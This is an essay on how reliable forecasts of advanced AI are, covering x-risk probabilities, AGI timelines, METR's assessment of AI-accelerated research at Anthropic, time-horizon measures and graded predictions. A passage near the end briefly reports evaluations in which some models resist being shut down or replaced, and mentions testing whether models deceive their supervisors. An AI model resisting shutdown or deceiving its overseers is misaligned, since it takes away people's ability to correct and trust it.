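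Perry didn't know how old the Earth was, but he showed that Kelvin's upper limit didn't follow from the evidence. Physicists settled the Earth's age only decades later, by measuring radioactive decay in rocks. According to American Scientist, adding the heat that radioactivity produces inside the Earth hardly changes the result of Kelvin's calculation, although people often blame his error on not knowing about it. In 100 million years, conduction would bring up heat from only the outermost 100 kilometres or so.

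### Why Carnot's result lasted

Kelvin's upper limit on the Earth's age depended on a particular account of the Earth's interior. Carnot's limit on efficiency holds for any heat engine, whether it uses steam, air or something nobody has thought of, so learning more about how a particular engine works can't overturn it. A conclusion is safer when it assumes fewer mechanisms. If an argument needs five independent assumptions and each is 90 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If one assumption is false, the conclusion might still be true, but the argument would no longer be a reason to believe it.

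An argument that makes few assumptions can still be unreliable, since Kelvin made only a few and one was badly wrong. General conclusions also give less information than specific ones. An engineer can use Carnot's limit to calculate that her engine's efficiency can't exceed 27 per cent between those two temperatures, but not whether it will reach 5 per cent. And two examples chosen with hindsight can't show how often this kind of reasoning succeeds.

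The same trade-off applies to AI. Consider the claim that AI would improve faster if a machine were better at AI research than the best human researchers. This depends on research helping to improve AI, better research helping more, and somebody being able to afford to run the machine. It doesn't depend on whether the machine is a language model. A prediction that AI would then improve ten times as fast is more like Kelvin's date for the Earth, because it needs a model of how long experiments take, how quickly the easy ideas run out and how many chips are available.

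### The theory nobody has thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though those theories fitted the evidence available at the time about as well as the ones they held. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. It matters because scientists often accept a theory after ruling out its rivals, which is a good method only if the correct theory is among those they considered.

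One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material, without anything passing from the parent's adult body. Stanford thinks today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too, especially where they can't observe a mechanism directly.

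Some philosophers reply that there are now far more scientists, with better instruments and strong incentives to find a rival's mistakes, so they should miss fewer alternatives. Stanford has answered that peer review and research funding favour cautious proposals. A more modest reply is that a missing theory may not affect a particular conclusion. For example, farmers who bred from their woolliest sheep got woollier lambs whether or not Darwin was right about the particles. So unconceived alternatives threaten a claim about AI only if some of them would make the claim false.

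A simple calculation shows how much difference they could make. Suppose a forecaster is 70 per cent confident that the right model is among those she has considered, and those models give some event a 10 per cent chance. Let q be the chance of the event if all her models are wrong. Her overall probability should be

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × q = 0.07 + 0.3q

She doesn't know q, but it must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, so the answer lies between 7 and 37 per cent. If she reports 10 per cent, she is assuming that q is 10 per cent too.

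In this example, the missing models can raise her estimate by 27 points but lower it by only 3, because the estimate was already low. If her models had given the event a 90 per cent chance, the range would be 63 to 93 per cent, most of it below her estimate. The calculation should therefore trouble someone who is nearly certain that AI will destroy humanity as much as someone who is nearly certain that it won't.

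### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

The forecaster's 70 per cent is also a guess, since no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this point in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that nobody can justify an estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI well enough for a government to restrict people's freedom because of it. They don't say that the claim "AI will cause human extinction by 2100" is meaningless, or that people shouldn't discuss its probability.

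In their view, two of the three ways a forecaster can defend a probability are to count similar cases and to use a trusted theory. Car insurers count similar cases, but nothing that has happened so far is much like extinction caused by AI. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that projecting from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low figure, but only for today's technology. Astronomers use a trusted theory when they estimate the risk from large asteroids by extending the pattern in thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI.

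That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on questions such as elections and wars, spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the median expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3 per cent chance, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good forecasting record would show whom to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who knows it too but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. They calculate that, under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. But they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference in skill. If both answered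 the same questions, about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, or about a thousand if all the events were less than 1 per cent likely. Exaggerating small risks is therefore easier to detect than they suggest. It would still be uncertain whether someone good at predicting rare floods would also be good at predicting what AI will do.

In her reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, only in vaguer words. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk, and she asks by how much. She also thinks people can learn from changes in a forecast. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34 per cent chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecast rose to 45 per cent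 by late January and 70 per cent by 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine" and 13 days before the invasion began.

This is a good argument for numbers in general, but Ukraine is an easier case than advanced AI. Forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border, compare earlier invasions, and soon find out whether they were right. Hickman is more convincing when she says that exercises like the 2022 tournament are most valuable for identifying the warning signs of a catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and someone who puts it at one in a million may still agree on which events should worry them.

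Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Aryeh Englander raised a different objection in the comments on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. He argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, governments should also check that their policies would do some good if it turned out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable way to decide who has to justify a law, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. A doctor who can't tell whether a lump is dangerous orders a test, because she has no more reason to send the patient home than to operate at once.

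Yudkowsky and Soares, who compared superintelligence to a forest fire, say in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* that superintelligence could kill everyone even if nobody ever understood it. To show that it would, they need further premises about what such a machine would want and whether people could stop it.

### Why the dates differ so much

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. The median expert on its panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Someone who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5).

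The AI Futures Project, a small research group, expects very large changes much sooner. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles about every four months. Extending this trend assumes that whatever drives it will continue, and an assumption of this kind led Kelvin to a wrong answer.

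Part of the gap comes from definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI only if it is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including tax law and psychotherapy as well as programming. One of the AI Futures Project's main milestones is an AI that could take over all the coding at a leading AI company. A person could consistently expect the coding AI within a few years and AGI in 2050. Forecasts on Metaculus also vary with the definition. In July 2026 its users expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 but the "first general AI system" in October 2032, though many of the same people probably answered both questions.

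The rest of the gap comes from different beliefs about the world. The AI Futures Project thinks machines able to do AI research would speed up progress so much that other abilities would soon follow. People who expect automated coding soon but AGI only in 2050 must think other occupations will take much longer. Researchers could ask both groups how many years would pass between the first AI that can do all of an AI company's coding and the first that beats nearly every lawyer, accountant and therapist. If one group said two years and the other twenty, they would disagree about how AI develops, whatever either of them meant by "AGI".

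## Can predictions about advanced AI be tested, and how have they fared?

Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" the following year. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as well as he could in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of such forecasts, marks Taelin's prediction false. It calls Musk's "mostly false" and says it is hard to judge because AI models have uneven abilities. Taelin's definition of AGI is eccentric, but it was specific enough for other people to check his prediction.

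### From a loose claim to a forecast

To turn a loose claim into a forecast, someone has to specify the ability it concerns, how to measure it, a threshold, a date, and, in advance, what result would count against it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this for a prediction by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. The post defines powerful AI more precisely, works out what would have to happen in the meantime, and puts the chance at around 6 per cent. It also criticises Anthropic for making no intermediate predictions, which people could use to notice that a forecast was going wrong before its date arrived.

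Eli Lifland, who helped write a detailed scenario called AI 2027, said in a podcast interview (AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true than specific ones. He still thought it worth working out specific hypotheses, even when each one is unlikely.

The example claim is that a machine better at AI research than the best human researchers would speed up the improvement of AI. The ability is AI research, which a judged contest with leading researchers could measure. Improvement could mean the rise in the best model's score on an index of many benchmarks. A threshold might be twice the pace that researchers managed before AI helped them, and a date might be one year after the machine starts work. The forecast is then:

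"In the year after a machine first beats leading researchers at their own work, the best model's score will rise at least twice as fast as it did before AI helped with research."

If the score rose only one and a half times as fast, the forecast would be wrong, but the example claim would still be right because progress would have sped up. If the score rose twice as fast but the company had also bought far more chips than usual, we could not tell how much the machine had contributed. To refute the example claim, we would need to see AI improve no faster with such a machine at work and with staff and chips growing as before.

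### Anthropic's yardstick

Anthropic uses a similar threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company counts the pace of progress as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two normally would. It compares the current pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it ever sustained without that help. To meet the threshold, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

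In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration".

Six weeks later METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, came to a different view after spending 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3.

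It is harder to tell how much of this AI caused, because Anthropic can't be compared with a version of itself whose researchers work without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the reason. Other causes, such as a hiring spree or a research breakthrough, may have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that they can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. This is less than a doubling, but Anthropic's definition doesn't require AI to be the only cause.

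Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a single jump in ability followed by the old rate of progress. The acceleration is much clearer when the company's unreleased models are included. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details might help other companies go faster too.

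METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already over the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed. The measurement was too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

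On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. A day later, in a document for its share sale, the company said the threshold had been met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. Anthropic's policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. That makes sense for a safety rule, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time benchmark scores show it.

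It makes less sense as a test. The filing names no future models and gives no size or date for the speed-up, so it is another loose prediction. Anthropic also changed the threshold during the year, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026). Companies may have good reasons to revise their rules, but a forecast is more convincing when the forecaster can't change the threshold.

None of these results tests the example claim directly, because no machine is yet known to be better at AI research than the best humans. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to being able to replace all its research staff. But if machines that fall short of the best researchers are already speeding up progress, better ones presumably would too.

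### How much help do researchers get?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its report, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast if progress has doubled. A model's ability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and on how efficiently its algorithms use that power. She multiplies the two together, so their growth rates add:

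growth in ability = growth in training compute + growth in efficiency

Suppose training compute and efficiency each used to contribute half of the total, 0.5 out of 1. To raise the total to 2 while training compute still contributes 0.5, efficiency has to contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. If efficiency had contributed two-thirds to begin with, it would need to grow only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the speed-up by using a range of 2 to 3.

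Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that

growth in efficiency ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Making efficiency grow 2 to 3 times as fast with the same chips would take 4 to 9 times as much research labour, the square of the speedup. She rounds this up to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. If labour counted for a third instead of the half she assumes, the range would be 8 to 27 times.

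Her estimate is close to that of Anthropic's own staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, those who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a trial in early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks on software they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. They took 19 per cent longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. AI models have improved so much since early 2025 that the 19 per cent figure is out of date, but there is no particular reason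 to think that people have become better at estimating their own speed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents (models that carry out tasks using tools) complete real research tasks by themselves. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. These answers show that the researchers value the agents, but the choices were hypothetical.

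OpenAI's figures show that machines are doing more of the work, but that doesn't mean AI is improving faster. For example, an agent that monitors a training run overnight frees a researcher from doing so, but the run takes just as long.

### Signposts that machines have passed

Researchers have often named a single achievement that would show that machines were close to human intelligence. Newell, Shaw and Simon chose chess in 1958, and so did Good in 1976. The 1958 paper also contains a warning that people who quote it often omit, though MIRI includes it. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that there might be a device that was very effective but as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg, though they saw no such device coming. A machine that used one could play excellent chess, but we would learn little about the mind from it.

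Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was much like their wheel. It examined about 200 million positions a second, whereas a grandmaster looks at very few. Simon and Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A machine did reach that standard, but it took almost forty years, and the achievement didn't mean what they had thought it would.

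Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling a machine from a human after five minutes of questions. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran two preregistered, randomised tests on separate groups of people. Each participant held simultaneous five-minute conversations with a person and a machine, then judged which was the person.

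| System | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to act like a human | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instruction | 56% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

If judges couldn't tell the difference, they would choose the machine half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than that, so in this test they took it for the human more often than they did the real person. LLaMa's 56 per cent was not significantly different from 50. GPT-4.5 easily passed by Turing's standard, about 25 years later than he predicted. But the conversations lasted only five minutes, and the Loebner Prize version would have lasted thirty. ELIZA, which mostly turns people's statements back into questions, did about as well as GPT-4o, which counts somewhat against the test.

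ARC Prize measures how well machines learn something new, using puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. When it released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, leading models scored in the low single figures. By the following February, a version of Google's Gemini 3 scored 84.6 per cent. In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, and the best model at first scored less than 1 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, or 99.9 per cent with the extra record of its reasoning. Both tests seemed to need general intelligence, and models did well on each within about a year, but many people, including ARC Prize, still didn't think AGI had arrived.

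Deep Blue could only play chess, and nobody thinks it had general intelligence, so its success refutes the claim that a machine would need general intelligence to play that well. The Turing test and ARC results are less conclusive, because people still disagree about whether the models that did well have general intelligence. Someone who once said that anything that passes a Turing test is generally intelligent can either accept that GPT-4.5 is generally intelligent or give up the rule. The results show that passing these tests doesn't settle the argument, but they don't show that general intelligence is unreal or that no machine could have it.

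Failing a test can also be informative. If a machine couldn't learn the rules of any new game, we would have good evidence that it lacked general intelligence, even though learning them wouldn't prove that it was generally intelligent.

### The length of a task

METR's best-known measure avoids the question of what intelligence is. METR pays skilled programmers and engineers to attempt a set of computing tasks, and records how long the successful ones take. For each task it uses the geometric mean of those times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, for example, that is √(1 × 4), or two hours. An AI model then tries the same tasks, usually six times each. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a curve to the model's results, which we can write as

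chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a person, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h the chance is one half, so the horizon is the length of task that the model would complete half the time. With β = 1, the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20 per cent of the time on tasks four times as long.

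The horizon measures difficulty, though people often misread it as the time for which a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The 50 per cent chance of success is an average, and a model's chance can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

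METR first found that horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates using more tasks, and the recent trend looked faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written in response, put it at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown hadn't come by November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold growth a year.

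The old task set could not have supported this reading. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Once a model can do nearly all the tasks in a set, its estimated horizon depends on a few hard ones and on the assumed shape of the curve. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. The November update adds much longer tasks.

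Even the shorter tasks may not be evenly spaced in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In that analysis, difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in earlier years may have been easier than it looked on METR's chart.

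A larger problem is that the tasks may not represent ordinary work well. They are mostly about software, and a program can check the answers. The people METR times are also new to each task, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests of judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing good evaluations is part of AI research, so the first result is a reason to doubt that today's models are better than the best researchers.

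OpenAI's figures suggest a similar gap. METR's measure implies that the best models complete half of tasks that take a person a week, but OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes data like this as evidence that charts of benchmark performance badly overstate what AI can do at work, and says the gap is widening. That criticism is fair if someone uses METR's chart to predict how many researchers a company will need, but METR never claimed to measure that. Its results remain good evidence of rapid progress on the kind of tasks it tests.

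### How forecasts have done

AI 2027, the scenario that Lifland co-wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others in April 2025, describes how AI might reach superintelligence within a few years. It includes enough numerical predictions to be graded. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, reports that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months.

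The group graded its own predictions, but it did record some embarrassing mistakes. AI Futures Project admits that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, because METR's trial with programmers had not yet come out. Other predictions were too cautious. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders says that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario, although their valuations were behind it when the predictions were graded.

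By November the same scenario looked too slow or too fast, depending on which part people checked. Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings about Anthropic show research accelerating several months earlier than AI 2027 predicted. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete 80 per cent of the time in real work grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 predicted. Both could be right, since a company's models can improve quickly on benchmarks while its agents still need a lot of help.

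Forecasters who expected slower progress have made mistakes too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, one question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6 per cent. A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, for which lower is better:

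score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The superforecasters' answer scores 0.95 and the experts' scores 0.84, while an answer of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. On the four AI benchmark questions the institute had marked by then, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 per cent, and experts about 25 per cent.

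This is evidence that both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. It isn't strong evidence, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so the four questions provide less evidence than four independent ones would. Optimists have also scored badly. Aidan McLaughlin gave a 60 per cent chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. None did, which gives him a Brier score of 0.36.

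Metaculus asks two questions about AGI, and its users' forecasts for them are about four years apart, probably in large part because the criteria differ. For the earlier date, a single system must pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a set of ambiguous sentences and on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn to play the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the later date, the Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and sound, and the system must also answer questions across many academic subjects, write difficult programs and assemble a model car. A language model could get much better at law and physics without bringing the later date any closer if no robot could yet follow the instructions for the car.

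Forecasts of what machines will be able to do are easier to check than forecasts of how they will use those abilities. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro predicted that machines pursuing almost any goal would try to acquire resources and protect themselves, because doing so would help them achieve it. Recent evaluations suggest that some models will resist being shut down or replaced in certain situations, but researchers dispute whether the models are protecting themselves or responding to how the testers set up the scenario. Omohundro also said that these tendencies would appear unless engineers explicitly counteracted them, so a machine that let people switch it off would be evidence against his prediction only if nobody had trained it to do so.

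### Claims that still have no test

The example claim can't be tested directly yet because engineers have not built a machine that meets its description, though they would know how to test the claim if they did. The same is true of the intelligence explosion. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the following 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this. Cotra says a naive extrapolation of METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year. She doesn't present this as a firm prediction, but if nothing like a superintelligence exists by November 2027, the extrapolation will have failed, although a slower explosion could still be on the way.

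Claims about machines far beyond the human level are much harder to test. No experiment on today's models can show directly whether people could keep control of a machine that outwitted them in every field. Researchers can test some of the premises, for instance by checking whether models deceive their supervisors, but any model they catch is by definition not yet as good at deception as the machines these claims are about.

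The claim that superintelligence would kill everyone is the hardest of all to test, because nobody would be left to confirm it if it came true. A safe superintelligence would count against it, and every step towards superintelligence could supply some evidence either way.
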